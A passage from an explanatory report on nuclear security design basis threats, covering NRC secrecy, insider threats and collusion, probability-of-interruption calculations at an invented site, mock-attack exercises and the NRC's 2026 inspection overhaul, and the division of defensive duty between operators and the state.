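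In 2007 the NRC removed several words from its DBTs that might have limited the threat it could set. The sabotage DBT had referred to "several persons" and the theft DBT to "a small group", phrases that the NRC called highly subjective. It also stopped describing the insider as an individual and the land vehicle as four-wheel drive. The NRC can now raise the threat more easily, but outsiders can learn less from the public text about what operators have to face.

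The NRC does not disclose the number of attackers, but it has described how it chose that number. Its analysts studied the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks over several years, including a few unusually large ones, as well as attacks on protected facilities and terrorists' own manuals on armed assault. This evidence still left room for judgment. Some commenters wanted the DBT to include at least as many attackers as the 19 who took part in the attacks of 11 September 2001. The NRC replied that one official report had described those attacks as four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI had counted a single act by four coordinated teams. An analyst could therefore record them as one group of 19 or as four groups of four or five. The NRC said it had considered both views, but the public cannot see how this affected the number it chose.

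### The dispute over secrecy

The main argument for secrecy is that attackers who read a published DBT would know what they had to exceed. If they knew that a site had to defeat five people, they could bring six or seven, and if they knew the size of the bomb its barriers had to withstand, they could build a larger one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission defends the secrecy by saying that the details would be useful to potential adversaries.

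This is a good reason to keep exact numbers secret, especially at sites that can only just defeat the DBT attacker. At a site that could also defeat twice as many people, attackers would gain much less from knowing the number. This is a weaker reason to keep general attributes secret, such as military training or automatic weapons, and the NRC publishes those.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the DBT is strong enough. People who live near a reactor can read that its guards must defeat well-armed attackers, but they can't find out how many. Several critics accused the NRC of "secret rulemaking". They argued that it could change the real requirements without public notice, in breach of the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires federal agencies to publish proposed rules and consider comments on them.

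The nuclear industry made a similar complaint for different reasons. Its representatives wanted the NRC to make the secret documents formally part of the rule, so that operators would have a say before the details changed. Otherwise, they argued, the NRC could impose costly changes without properly analyzing the burden.

The NRC replied that the public rule contained everything operators were legally required to do. The adversary characteristics documents were guidance and not legally enforceable, so the law allowed the agency to change them without public comment. Making them part of the rule might also have exposed them to disclosure. The NRC added that the public had been able to comment on the number of attackers, the amount of explosive and the types of weapons without seeing any secret information.

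This reply may be sound in law, but it understates how much the secret documents matter in practice. An operator needs the number in the guidance to plan its guard force, and one that planned for fewer attackers would have trouble getting its security plan approved. The NRC acknowledged that future changes to the documents might force operators to revise their plans, and that such changes would require a documented evaluation. The public could suggest a number of attackers but could not tell whether the NRC's number was too low.

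Some outsiders did see the details. The NRC shared drafts with the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, and with the states of New Jersey and Illinois, all of which had the necessary clearance and had shown a need to know. Critics objected that industry had access while the public did not. The NRC answered that the institute needed the documents to help operators plan their defences, and said it had neither received nor considered private comments on the rule.

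The example of the two states suggests a compromise, in which a state government examines the numbers without revealing them to attackers. The state has good reason to object if the DBT is too weak, because its residents would suffer from a successful attack and it does not have to pay for the plant's guards. The public still has to trust the state's conclusion, but it no longer has to rely on the NRC alone.

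Congress also requires the NRC to report every year on its mock attacks, in a classified and a public version. The reports help people judge whether sites can defeat the attacker in the DBT, but are much less useful for judging whether that attacker is realistic, because a site could pass every exercise against a DBT that was too weak.

### Detailed rules alongside the threat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls its DBTs performance-based, but its rules for power reactors also prescribe many specific measures. According to the NRC, the current rules require at least ten armed responders at a reactor site, a minimum level of lighting, a security program review at least every 24 months, four tactical drills a year and 40 hours of on-the-job training for guards. The IAEA calls this mix of performance-based and prescriptive requirements a combined approach.

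A fixed number of responders may not suit every site, and detailed rules can become outdated. The lighting requirement is based on the assumption that people have to see intruders with their own eyes, but the NRC says modern sensors can detect them more reliably and at a greater distance. The NRC's 2026 proposal would drop the fixed number of responders and many other detailed requirements, but would still require operators to defend against the DBT.

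When the DBT is secret, detailed rules have one advantage: anybody can read them. The public cannot find out how many attackers a reactor must defeat, but it can find out that the reactor has at least ten armed responders. Under the proposal, each operator would work out how many responders it needed and record the number in its security plan, which is not public. The NRC would still check the plan, and the defence might well be better, but the public would no longer know the minimum number of responders.

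## Insiders and their collusion with outside attackers

A reactor's armed responders can do little if the person watching the alarms is working with the attackers. Most attributes in a DBT describe what attackers bring, and an operator can counter a sixth attacker or a larger explosive charge with more guards or thicker steel. Inside help weakens the defence, so the same people and equipment can achieve more. The two burglars at the invented store needed only crowbars because a technician had switched off the sensors.

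Public evidence on nuclear theft points strongly to insiders. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, the nuclear security scholars Bunn and Sagan (2014) report that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the other cases, nobody had noticed that the material was missing, and Bunn and Sagan infer that insiders took it too. The inference is reasonable, though a theft that nobody noticed leaves little evidence about who did it.

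### Access, authority and knowledge

The IAEA's 2020 guide *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* defines an insider as somebody with authorised access to a facility, its activities or its sensitive information who could commit or assist a malicious act. This definition covers loyal employees as well as disloyal ones. It also covers contractors, equipment vendors, emergency crews and the regulator's inspectors.

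Insiders have at least one of three advantages over outsiders. Access lets them enter areas, handle equipment or log in to computers, sometimes remotely. Authority lets them carry out operations and give orders to other staff. Their knowledge may include the layout, the procedures and how guards respond. One advantage can be enough. For example, a manager at headquarters who rarely enters the plant could still issue a counterfeit delivery order that sends material to an outside address.

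Insiders can also choose the weakest target and the best moment, and spread an act over months. They may take small amounts of material repeatedly, or do one suspicious thing and wait to see whether anyone reacts. The steel door was easy to judge because the attack had a clear order, from the alarm to the delay at the door to the arrival of the guards. The IAEA warns that the idea of a timeline may not apply to insiders. Barriers also lose much of their value against them, especially in computer systems, where someone with valid credentials may meet no delay.

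### What insiders are willing to do

The IAEA sorts insiders by how far they will go. The table sets out its four categories and what is likely to stop each.

| Category | What the insider does | What can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Unwitting | Gives an attacker information or access without realising it | Training, and limits on what each person can reach |
| Passive | Supplies information and takes no other part | A high chance of being identified |
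| Active, non-violent | Opens doors, disables or ignores alarms, or steals by stealth | A challenge from colleagues, or a high chance of being identified |
| Active, violent | Does the same, and is willing to use force against people | The response used against outside attackers |

Active but non-violent insiders may risk being detected, but probably not being identified, so they might set off an alarm if nobody could tell who did it. A reliable record of who entered a room may therefore deter them more than another alarm would. It would do less against a violent insider, whom guards have to stop by force. An insider who planned to avoid violence may still turn to it when cornered.

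How a person became an insider threat affects which precautions work. Some attackers get themselves hired, or win a contract, to use the access later. Checks on identity and work history before employment are partly meant to catch them. Others develop a motive after years in the job, through debt, ideology or a grievance, and only repeated checks have much chance of detecting the change. An outside group may recruit an employee with money or force one to help through blackmail. Attackers can also deceive employees, for instance with an email that seems to come from a colleague. Screening for bad motives won't identify these employees because they don't intend any harm.

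### What a DBT records about insiders

The IAEA's model DBT has separate rows for the "contributing insider" in a physical attack and in a cyberattack. The physical options include a security guard, a maintenance technician and someone who handles nuclear material. For cyberattacks, the IAEA lists an ordinary user of the control systems, an administrator and an outside vendor. The separate rows are useful because a guard may have no computer privileges that would help an attacker, and a vendor may update software remotely without ever visiting the site.

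The form has no row for the number of insiders, although the IAEA wants analysts to consider that number in the threat assessment. The burglars' entries list a maintenance technician for the physical attack and an administrator of the alarm system for the cyberattack. These were the same person, but a reader could easily assume that the burglars had two accomplices.

American regulations also leave the number of insiders unclear. Under *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, outside attackers may have active or passive inside help, "or both". Passive help means supplying information. Active help ranges from letting attackers in to joining a violent attack, so it covers two of the IAEA's categories. "Both" could mean one employee who supplies information and opens a door, or two employees with one task each. The separate entry for "an internal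 threat" gives no number either. The NRC stopped describing the insider as an individual in 2007, and the public text has since been compatible with one insider or several.

### Theft and sabotage by staff

In 1992 Leonid Smirnov stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from the Luch Production Association in Podolsk, Russia. He was a trusted employee who had worked there for many years, so he already had the access and knowledge an outsider would have needed to acquire. Bunn and Sagan use the case to show that checks at hiring are not enough. Smirnov's theft is unusually well documented, partly because he gave interviews. Much less is known about thefts discovered only when the stolen material turned up.

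In 1982, Rodney Wilkinson worked with the African National Congress, which was fighting apartheid, to attack the Koeberg nuclear power plant in South Africa. He was an active insider, and he used his access to set off explosives on the steel head of a reactor vessel, which an armed group would have had to fight to reach. According to Bunn and Sagan, the attack appears to have been meant to send a message to management, not to spread radioactivity. The plant had not begun operating, which fits their view that spreading radioactivity was not the aim. Their claim about management is less convincing, because a liberation movement's message was presumably for the government. Some of the detail comes from interviews with Wilkinson, who may not be the best judge of how others saw the attack.

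Evidence of sabotage is often weaker than this. In 2012 staff at the San Onofre plant in California found a fault in a backup diesel generator that would have made it fail in an emergency. The plant's operator told the NRC that it had found "evidence of potential tampering". Bunn and Sagan call this apparent insider sabotage, but the operator's wording does not establish who was responsible or whether the damage was deliberate. An older NRC study counted 32 "possibly deliberate" damaging acts at American reactors and reactor construction sites between 1974 and 1980, and attributed most of them to insiders. A regulator can conclude from such figures that insiders damage equipment, but not how many of them wanted to release radiation.

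The clearest example of coercion is the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. The bank required two managers to open the vault together so that no single manager could rob it. Thieves got around this rule by kidnapping both managers' families and forcing the two men to help, and they took £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but he was acquitted. Bunn and Sagan's account treats the thieves' link to the Provisional Irish Republican Army as an allegation.

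The robbery also shows a gap in the IAEA's categories. The IAEA assumes that passive and non-violent insiders will stop when they are likely to be identified, but someone whose family is in danger may carry on anyway.

### One insider or several?

Operators have good defences against an insider who acts alone. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with the most sensitive material. For the rule to work, the IAEA says, both people must be able to recognise an unauthorised act, and each must have a clear view of the other and of the material. Managers should also change the pairs where they can, because old friends stop watching each other. Separation of duties divides the work so that no single person has enough access, authority or knowledge to complete a malicious act.

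Both measures force an insider to depend on someone else, who could be a second insider. Suppose the store requires a companion for anyone who works on the alarms, and has a separate control room that sees when a sensor goes off. A technician who bribes only the companion or only the control room can still be caught by the other. To defeat both measures, the technician needs two ordinary accomplices, or one supervisor who can approve working alone and tell the control room to expect a fault. A DBT that assumes "two insiders" is therefore incomplete unless it also states their roles.

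The case for assuming one insider begins with expert opinion. Bunn and Sagan cite a survey of security specialists from most of the countries that hold highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Most rated a single insider as a highly credible threat. None gave several insiders working together that rating, and only a few called such a conspiracy even somewhat credible. Their doubt is sensible because an insider who approaches a colleague risks being reported. But the survey measures opinion, and the specialists may share the blind spots of the organisations they work for.

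Cost is another reason. Adding one person to a post that operates day and night takes roughly five more employees if each works 35 hours a week, and all five are potential insiders. Analysis also becomes harder, because a site with 200 employees has 200 possible lone insiders but 19,900 possible pairs. Analysts can shorten the list by grouping people by role, but the IAEA still considers it challenging to write enough collusion scenarios. It suggests evaluating the measures that make collusion difficult, such as surveillance and divided access. There is also no obvious limit to the number of insiders to consider, because any argument for two can become an argument for three.

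Precautions against conspiracies may also damage trust among staff. Employees who feel that managers treat every friendship as a possible plot may become resentful, and Bunn and Sagan report that disgruntlement is a key driver of insider threats in settings from shops to computer departments. Resentful employees are also less likely to report odd behaviour. This is a good reason for operators to introduce such precautions carefully, but a weaker reason to leave conspiracies out of the DBT, because some useful measures, such as changing who is paired with whom, need not accuse anybody.

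Rotation also has limits. If managers draw one pair at random for each shift from forty authorised people, two conspirators will work together once every 780 shifts on average. With only ten authorised people, that rises to once every 45 shifts. The IAEA also wants operators to keep the number of people with access as low as possible. Doing so leaves conspirators fewer colleagues to recruit but pairs them more often.

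The main argument for assuming more than one insider is that conspiracies happen. They made up about 10 percent of the crimes in a database from RAND, an American research organisation, that Bunn and Sagan cite. The database covers only known crimes, so it may miss the most successful conspiracies. In a nuclear case in 1998, a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. The Russian security service announced the attempt and claimed credit for stopping it. Neither that announcement nor a ministry official's later public comments identified the material, which Bunn learned from another official. The case is serious evidence, but outsiders have little to check it against.

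Treating insiders as independent of one another would also be a mistake, as it was with the two cooling pumps that shared a room. Colleagues can recruit each other, and one gang can threaten two of them at once, as happened at the Northern Bank. The two managers there did not need to trust each other or agree on a plan, so the usual reason for doubting conspiracies did not apply.

The case for assuming at least two insiders seems stronger for material that could make a bomb, because a theft could be catastrophic and relatively few people handle such material, which limits the cost of watching them. At less dangerous sites, a regulator could reasonably assume one insider. Bunn and Sagan go further and recommend substantial protection against a small group of insiders "wherever possible". They also recommend having staff play the conspirators to find affordable ways to stop them.

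### How organisations misjudge their own staff

Bunn and Sagan drew their lessons from failures at nuclear sites and in intelligence agencies, armies, banks and other organisations. Studying failures can show which mistakes are worth avoiding, but not how often organisations make the same mistakes without suffering an attack. Several of their examples are still hard to dismiss.

Organisations that see their staff as a carefully chosen elite tend to look for danger outside. After death threats against the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984, her security service added guards to keep attackers out of her residence. Officials suggested moving Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter because she had ordered an assault on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple. She refused, and two of the Sikh bodyguards killed her. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not overrule security professionals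 for political reasons. The case is better evidence for their warning against assuming loyalty than for judging guards by their community, which reveals little about any individual guard.

Adding guards does not always improve security, because guards can be insider threats themselves. In the RAND database, guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. An operator that hires guards to meet a stronger outside attacker should therefore consider what the new guards could do as insiders.

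Warning signs often go unreported. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, with unescorted access outside the most vital areas, and was arrested in Yemen in 2010 over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. According to an NRC report, he had called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and spoken of a coming holy war. The rules required his colleagues to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of his fellow union members did. In a study of computer sabotage by insiders, 97 percent of the saboteurs had already worried colleagues or supervisors. That figure is of limited use for predicting sabotage, because it does not count the employees who worried somebody and never attacked anything.

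Managers can also rely too much on one device. Researchers tested 120 types of tamper-indicating seal and found they could defeat every one without detection by the usual inspections. At a Russian institute that Bunn visited in the mid-2000s, staff switched off the more sensitive of two radiation monitors every Thursday because work in the building next door triggered it, and every employee knew the schedule.

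Bunn and Sagan also warn against assuming that a site is secure once its defences can stop the DBT attacker on the routes the designers considered. Insiders are well placed to find other routes because they work alongside those defences every day.

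## From a list of attributes to a tested defence

An operator with a DBT knows what its attackers can do, but not how they would use those abilities at its own site. It has to imagine the attacks, design a defence against them, describe that defence in a security plan and show that it would work. It can show this partly by calculation, and American reactors also test their defences with mock attacks.

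### Building attack scenarios

Analysts start by identifying the target, which for a thief is the nuclear material. A saboteur's target is harder to identify, because a reactor has spare equipment and can survive the loss of some of it. American operators therefore work with target sets, which the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* defines as the minimum combinations of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. If either of two pumps can cool the core, both belong to the set, and guards need to save only one to prevent the damage.

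The analysts then trace the pathways by which attackers could reach the target, and turn the attributes in the DBT into times and probabilities. Tools and explosives determine how long a door holds. Stealth and knowledge of the site affect whether a sensor detects anyone, while numbers and weapons matter most once the guards arrive. The IAEA wants detection probabilities to reflect the tactics attackers would use to evade or defeat each sensor. For example, a manufacturer's detection figure for people climbing a fence is of little use in estimating whether the sensor would detect somebody digging under it. Analysts should also consider whether the attackers know of places on the site to hide themselves or their tools.

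Cyberattacks complicate the scenarios. The IAEA considers a cyberattack alone very unlikely to be enough for theft, since somebody still has to carry the material away. But it could blind a camera, delay the guards or corrupt the records that would show material was missing. A scenario may therefore need to begin weeks before anyone approaches the fence.

### When an alarm counts

Under the principle of timely detection, an alarm counts only if the delay remaining after it is longer than the response time, because otherwise the guards arrive too late to stop the attack. The remaining delay is the time the attackers still need to cross open ground, get through barriers and finish the job. The response time includes the seconds it takes somebody to check a camera and decide that the alarm is real, as well as the time the guards take to get into position.

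Consider an invented site where the response takes 300 seconds. Attackers on the most likely pathway pass three alarms.

| Alarm | Probability of detection | Delay remaining | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, at the fence | 0.5 | 420 seconds | Yes |
| Second, at the building wall | 0.8 | 330 seconds | Yes |
| Third, at the vault | 0.9 | 150 seconds | No |

The third alarm is the most reliable, but guards responding to it would arrive 150 seconds too late to stop the attack. The alarm could still help the police start a pursuit. An operator that judged its sensors only by how often they detect people would rate this one highest, even though it does the least to stop the attack.

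### From alarms to effectiveness

The probability of interruption is the chance that the guards arrive before the attackers finish. The attackers avoid interruption only if every alarm that counts misses them. To find the probability, multiply the chances of a miss and subtract the result from 1:

Interruption = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

p₁ to pₙ are the detection probabilities of the alarms that count. At the invented site, the first alarm misses half of all attackers and the second misses a fifth, so the probability of interruption is 1 − (0.5 × 0.2), or 0.90.

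Guards who arrive in time can still lose the fight. Neutralisation is the probability that they stop the attackers once they have interrupted them, whether by arresting them, killing them or driving them off. The effectiveness of the whole system is the product of the two:

Effectiveness = interruption × neutralisation

If neutralisation is 0.8, effectiveness is 0.90 × 0.8, or 0.72. Out of 100 such attacks, 28 would succeed, 10 because no alarm went off in time and 18 because the attackers beat the guards. This breakdown helps the operator decide what to improve. Perfect alarms would raise effectiveness only to 0.80, while guards who never lost would raise it to 0.90.

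### How attributes interact

Suppose the regulator now gives the attackers in the DBT better tools, which cut the delay between the second and third alarms by 90 seconds. The delay remaining after the first alarm falls from 420 seconds to 330, which still gives the guards enough time. The delay remaining after the second falls from 330 seconds to 240, which is less than the guards need. The second sensor works as well as before, but its alarm now comes too late, so the probability of interruption drops to 0.50.

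If the attackers keep their old tools but have an insider who disables the first alarm, the second alarm still comes in time, and the probability of interruption is 0.80. If they have both the new tools and the insider, the first alarm is disabled and the second comes too late, so the probability of interruption is zero.

| Attackers | Alarms that count | Interruption | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
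| Original DBT | First and second | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Better tools | First | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Insider | Second | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Better tools and insider | None | 0 | 0 |

The tools alone reduce the probability of interruption by 0.40, and the insider alone reduces it by 0.10. Against attackers who have both, the probability falls to zero, not to the 0.40 that adding the two losses would give, because each attribute removes the alarm that the site relies on against the other. A regulator that considered the attributes one at a time might conclude that insiders hardly mattered at this site.

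A DBT therefore has to make clear which attributes can occur together, and analysts have to test the combinations. The IAEA's warning against adding up the worst features of different groups still applies. But tools are easy to buy, and owning them doesn't make it harder to recruit a technician, so an attacker with both is realistic enough to include.

The operator could fix the design by adding a barrier that delays attackers by 160 seconds after the third alarm. That alarm would then leave 310 seconds, so both it and the second alarm would count. Even against attackers with better tools and an insider, the probability of interruption would be 1 − (0.2 × 0.1), or 0.98. The same barrier would not help if it were placed outside the fence, before the first alarm.

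### Where the calculation can mislead

Multiplying the chances of a miss assumes that the alarms fail independently, but they may share a power supply, or a tired operator may be watching both screens. If every attacker who got past the second alarm had also got past the first, the probability of interruption at the original site would be 0.80 instead of 0.90. An insider in the alarm station might make every alarm fail at once.

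Some of the inputs are little better than guesses. Engineers can time a technician cutting through a door, but they can't easily measure how a sensor performs against somebody who has spent months studying it. Small errors can also change the result a great deal. The second alarm leaves the guards only 30 seconds to spare, so if they took 340 seconds to respond, the probability of interruption would fall from 0.90 to 0.50. Response times vary from day to day. If the guards arrived in under 330 seconds in seven attacks out of ten, and took between 330 and 420 seconds in the other three, the probability of interruption would average 0.78. Analysts can show this range, which is more honest than giving a single figure with two decimal places.

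Attackers also adapt. Those who know the site will move quietly until it is too late for the guards to catch them, then blast through whatever remains. Average detection rates and delays will therefore overstate how well the defence works against them. They may also choose another route. If a second route has an effectiveness of 0.55, raising the first from 0.72 to 0.95 does nothing to stop attackers who know about both.

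Neutralisation is probably the hardest input to estimate, because it depends on who would win a gunfight that has not happened. Mock attacks give regulators some evidence.

### Mock attacks on reactors

In a force-on-force exercise, a team plays the DBT attacker and tries to reach a target while the site's guards try to stop it. This tests detection, delay, response and combat skills together. The NRC has run such exercises at power plants since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

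By 1998 the NRC had used mock attacks to test security at 57 of the 68 plants then operating. At 27 of those 57, the guards failed to stop the attackers from causing a simulated meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened security in advance. These figures come from *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026). Edwin Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and has long pressed the NRC for stronger security. By his account, the industry responded to the results by lobbying against the testing program. The NRC cancelled it in the summer of 1998, then reinstated it after objections from its own staff reached the press.

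The NRC suspended force-on-force exercises after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and brought back a redesigned version in November 2004. A 2005 law requires the NRC to conduct security evaluations that include these exercises at least once every three years. The exercises must simulate the DBT "to the maximum extent practicable", and the NRC must mitigate conflicts of interest that could affect the results.

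Under the exercise format in use in 2025, inspectors first spent a week at the site. They toured it, studied its defence plan and played out attacks on a mock-up, with advice from members of US Special Operations Command. They then wrote scenarios aimed at possible weak points. The mock attackers turned these into detailed missions and rehearsed them over the next two weeks. Meanwhile, the operator could object to anything it considered unrealistic or beyond the DBT. In the exercise itself, one guard force fought the attackers with laser equipment and weapons that fired blanks, while a second kept protecting the plant.

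An exercise was effective if the guards protected the whole target set, marginal if they lost part of it, and ineffective if they lost all of it. The inspectors called it indeterminate if an anomaly, such as a serious mistake by the people controlling the exercise, distorted the result.

### What the results can show

In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises at power plants and one fuel facility. Thirty were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. From 2018 to 2025 it recorded eight ineffective exercises, never more than two in a year. Even allowing for changes in the tests, this is a great improvement on the 1990s, as Lyman accepts. He adds that about 5 to 10 percent of plants still fail each year. The published counts average one ineffective exercise a year, which fits the bottom of that range if the 18 inspections in 2025 were typical, but two of the eight years had none.

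A good result is weaker evidence about an individual site. Guards at a site with a true effectiveness of 0.72 would win two independent exercises in a row 52 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent at a site with an effectiveness of 0.95. An inspector who sees two wins can't tell with any confidence which kind of site it is.

Exercises are better at finding particular faults. The NRC reports that they continue to reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in a security plan. For example, inspectors have advised guards on how to move and identify targets to avoid shooting each other. A calculation that assumes a neutralisation probability of 0.8 would not reveal that problem.

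Exercises also differ from real attacks in ways that can distort the result. The NRC calls these differences artificialities. Guards know roughly when the attack will come, and nobody expects to die. Controllers call time-outs and simulate explosions. Some tactics are especially hard to reproduce, such as entry through narrow openings in a security boundary. Advance warning favours the guards, but a clumsy simulation may favour the attackers by letting them through an opening that would stop them in a real attack.

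### The 2026 overhaul

The NRC voted on 3 April 2026 to change its security inspections, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), though the memorandum recording the decision, *Staff Requirements* (2026), is dated 2 April. Under the memorandum, the NRC will stop leading the exercises when the current three-year cycle ends in 2028. After that, inspectors will observe a single exercise run by the operator.

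In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the NRC's staff proposed an inspection every three years with two agency-led exercises, and no separate observation of an exercise run by the operator. They argued that a single exercise might end quickly or test only one narrow line of attack. The commissioners instead kept one agency-led exercise per inspection for the current cycle, along with the observation. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had asked in July 2025 for agency-led exercises to end altogether.

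The staff also proposed to cut the whole program of routine security inspections from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. The share for force-on-force exercises would fall from 131 hours to between 48 and 69, with the lower figure for plants that write their own scenarios. These totals exaggerate the cut somewhat, because 287 hours is the nominal figure for the old program and the new figures are minimums. The old program's minimum was 216 hours a year, so the reduction from minimum to minimum would be 21 to 31 percent instead of 41 to 48 percent. The final figures will differ from the staff's estimate because the commissioners changed the plan for exercises.

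Part of the saving comes from merging eight inspection procedures into two. One of the new procedures, set out in the NRC's *Security Operations* (2026), takes 16 to 24 hours a year and is done by the resident inspectors, who are based at the plants. Lyman objects that these inspectors are already overworked and lack specialist security training. The staff planned to give them limited training.

Computer security inspections will take place every three years instead of every two because, according to the staff, operators now comply better. Cybersecurity findings did fall in 2025, but they still made up 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants, which makes this a surprising area to inspect less often.

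These changes affect how the NRC checks its rules, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's separate proposal of June 2026 would change the rules themselves.

### No more pass or fail

The commissioners also approved the staff's plan to stop labelling exercises "effective" or "ineffective". An ineffective exercise used to lead to a formal finding, though only at the lowest of four levels of significance. Losing an exercise will no longer count as a finding in itself, but the operator will still have to correct any weaknesses, and inspectors will review a sample of the corrections.

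The staff argue that artificialities can skew the outcome, and that the labels encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. This is plausible, because an operator that expects a grade has a reason to argue for an easier attack. But the change also means that the public, which already can't read how many attackers a plant must defeat, will no longer learn how often the guards lost. The staff expect the annual report to Congress to need a new format, because there will be no formal outcomes to include.

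A further change would limit how many attributes of the DBT a scenario can use against a plant at once. The NRC's staff say this would keep scenarios challenging but reasonable for a private guard force, though they accept that people may think the exercises no longer test the full DBT. The industry is developing a scoring method for the limit, similar to one at the Department of Energy, and the staff will evaluate it before use. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) lists a closed meeting about it with the Nuclear Energy Institute on 22 April.

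At the invented site, such a limit could hide the worst weakness. The defence has some chance against attackers with better tools and a better chance against attackers with an insider, but none against attackers with both. If that combination scored more points than the limit allows, no exercise would reveal the weakness. A sensible limit would exclude only combinations that real attackers are unlikely to achieve, and the companies that pay for the guards are not the best judges of where to set it.

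### Can operators test themselves?

Lyman's main objection to the vote is that it creates a conflict of interest. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), he called the future exercises "a stage-managed event". An operator that finds a serious weakness may have to pay for new barriers or more guards, so it has a reason not to test thoroughly. A company that tested its own protection of AI model weights would have a similar reason.

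The NRC's description of its safeguards supports his point. In the exercises it leads, the NRC relies on an independent team of mock attackers, standard laser equipment and scenarios that its inspectors write. It uses none of these when it observes exercises that operators run. Unless the NRC adds new safeguards, observation will be the only one left after 2028.

But the existing exercises were not fully independent of the industry. The Nuclear Energy Institute manages one of the two teams of mock attackers, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra manage the other. NRC inspectors and military advisers oversee both.

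Jeremy Groom, the acting director of the NRC's Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, defended the changes in comments to Nuclear News, though he was not answering Lyman directly. He said that the agency would never hand all control to the operator and would still choose the target. He argued that operators know their plants better than the NRC does, so their involvement would make the scenarios more realistic.

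Groom's assurance fits the rules for the current cycle. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the NRC will choose the target sets, the lines of attack and the attributes to test. An operator that opts for a larger role will then write the detailed scenario, which the NRC will review. For the period after 2028, the NRC's memorandum commits the agency only to observing.

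His argument about knowledge also supports both sides, because people who know where a plant is weak can send the mock attackers there or keep them away. Dropping the grades gives the operator somewhat less reason to hide weaknesses, because it can lose an exercise without receiving a finding. The operator would still have to pay for the repairs, so Lyman's objection stands, even if his comparison with wrestling assumes the worst of every operator.

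Lyman also calls the change "legally dubious". The law requires the NRC to conduct the evaluations, but it doesn't explicitly specify who must run the exercises within them. It also lets the NRC decide which measures against conflicts of interest are necessary and appropriate. The agency could address much of the objection by continuing to choose the scenarios and send in outside attackers after 2028. Its staff have until June 2028 to present a plan for the transition.

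## Where the operator's duty stops and the state's begins

Mock attackers in an NRC exercise normally have to keep to the numbers, weapons and tactics in the DBT, but real attackers may exceed them. Under the IAEA guide, each state chooses a level of attacker capability above which the state has prime responsibility for the response. The DBT describes attackers below that level, and any above it are considered beyond the design basis.

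The operator may still have to help hold off attackers who exceed the DBT, or limit the damage they do. The IAEA wants the state's contingency plan to cover such attackers and to fit with the operator's own plan. Suppose the DBT for the store with the steel door contains five attackers, and twelve turn up. The guards can still raise the alarm, slow the attackers down and tell the police which door they are using, even though they don't have to beat all twelve.

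### Credible attackers and fair demands

Setting the threshold takes two judgments. The first is which attackers are credible, and it depends on intelligence. The second is which of those attackers the state can fairly ask a private company to defeat. That depends on what weapons the company's guards may lawfully carry, how much the protection would cost and how quickly the state could send help.

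Suppose the authority in charge of the store finds three attacks credible: five people with explosives, twelve with machine guns, and a light aircraft packed with explosives. It makes the operator responsible for stopping the five, the police for the twelve and the air force for the aircraft. If it records only the attack by five people, readers may assume it thought the other two implausible, and the police and the air force may never learn that they are responsible for them. But putting all three into the DBT would require the operator to defend against attacks it could not stop.

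The IAEA's procedure helps to separate the judgment of what attackers can do from the judgment of what defenders can handle. The authority must ignore existing defences when it assesses the threat, and it considers the defenders' limits only later, when it adjusts the attributes for policy. By then the threat assessment already includes the stronger attackers, so anyone cleared to read both the assessment and the DBT can see which attackers the DBT leaves out.

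### What moves the assumed attacker up or down

The IAEA expects most policy factors to make the attacker in the DBT stronger. An authority may want a margin because analysts disagree about the intelligence, because the threat may grow, or because it fears a capability it has almost no information about. Public confidence tends to have the same effect, since people who live near a reactor may not accept a defence that only just meets the known threat. Neighbouring countries also matter, because they want to be confident in the state's security and may have armed groups of their own that could cross the border.

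Cost-benefit analysis is the only factor that the IAEA thinks might weaken the attacker defined in the design basis threat. The authority compares the facility's value to society, the harm from a successful attack and the cost of preventing it. It may also ask what the same money would achieve elsewhere. For example, $10 million a year might pay either for guards to defend the store against three more attackers or for the first proper fence around a chemical works where an attack could kill as many people. In that case, the fence may be the better use of the money.

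Cost can also be a reason to plan for a stronger attacker. The guide suggests that a state might design a new facility to withstand a greater threat than the current one, because adding protection after the facility opens may cost more.

The guide also lists the division of responsibility between state and operator among the factors likely to strengthen the attacker defined in the DBT. American experience suggests that the division can weaken that attacker instead, because a regulator that makes the state responsible for defending against an attack can drop that attack from the DBT.

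American law treats cost differently than the IAEA does. A 1987 court ruling bars the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from considering cost when it decides how much protection is adequate, although it may weigh the cost of anything it requires beyond that. In its 2007 notice, the NRC said it had based the DBTs on attackers against whom a private security force "can reasonably be expected to defend". Critics suspected that the word "reasonably" allowed the NRC to consider cost when setting the DBTs.

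### Enemies of the United States

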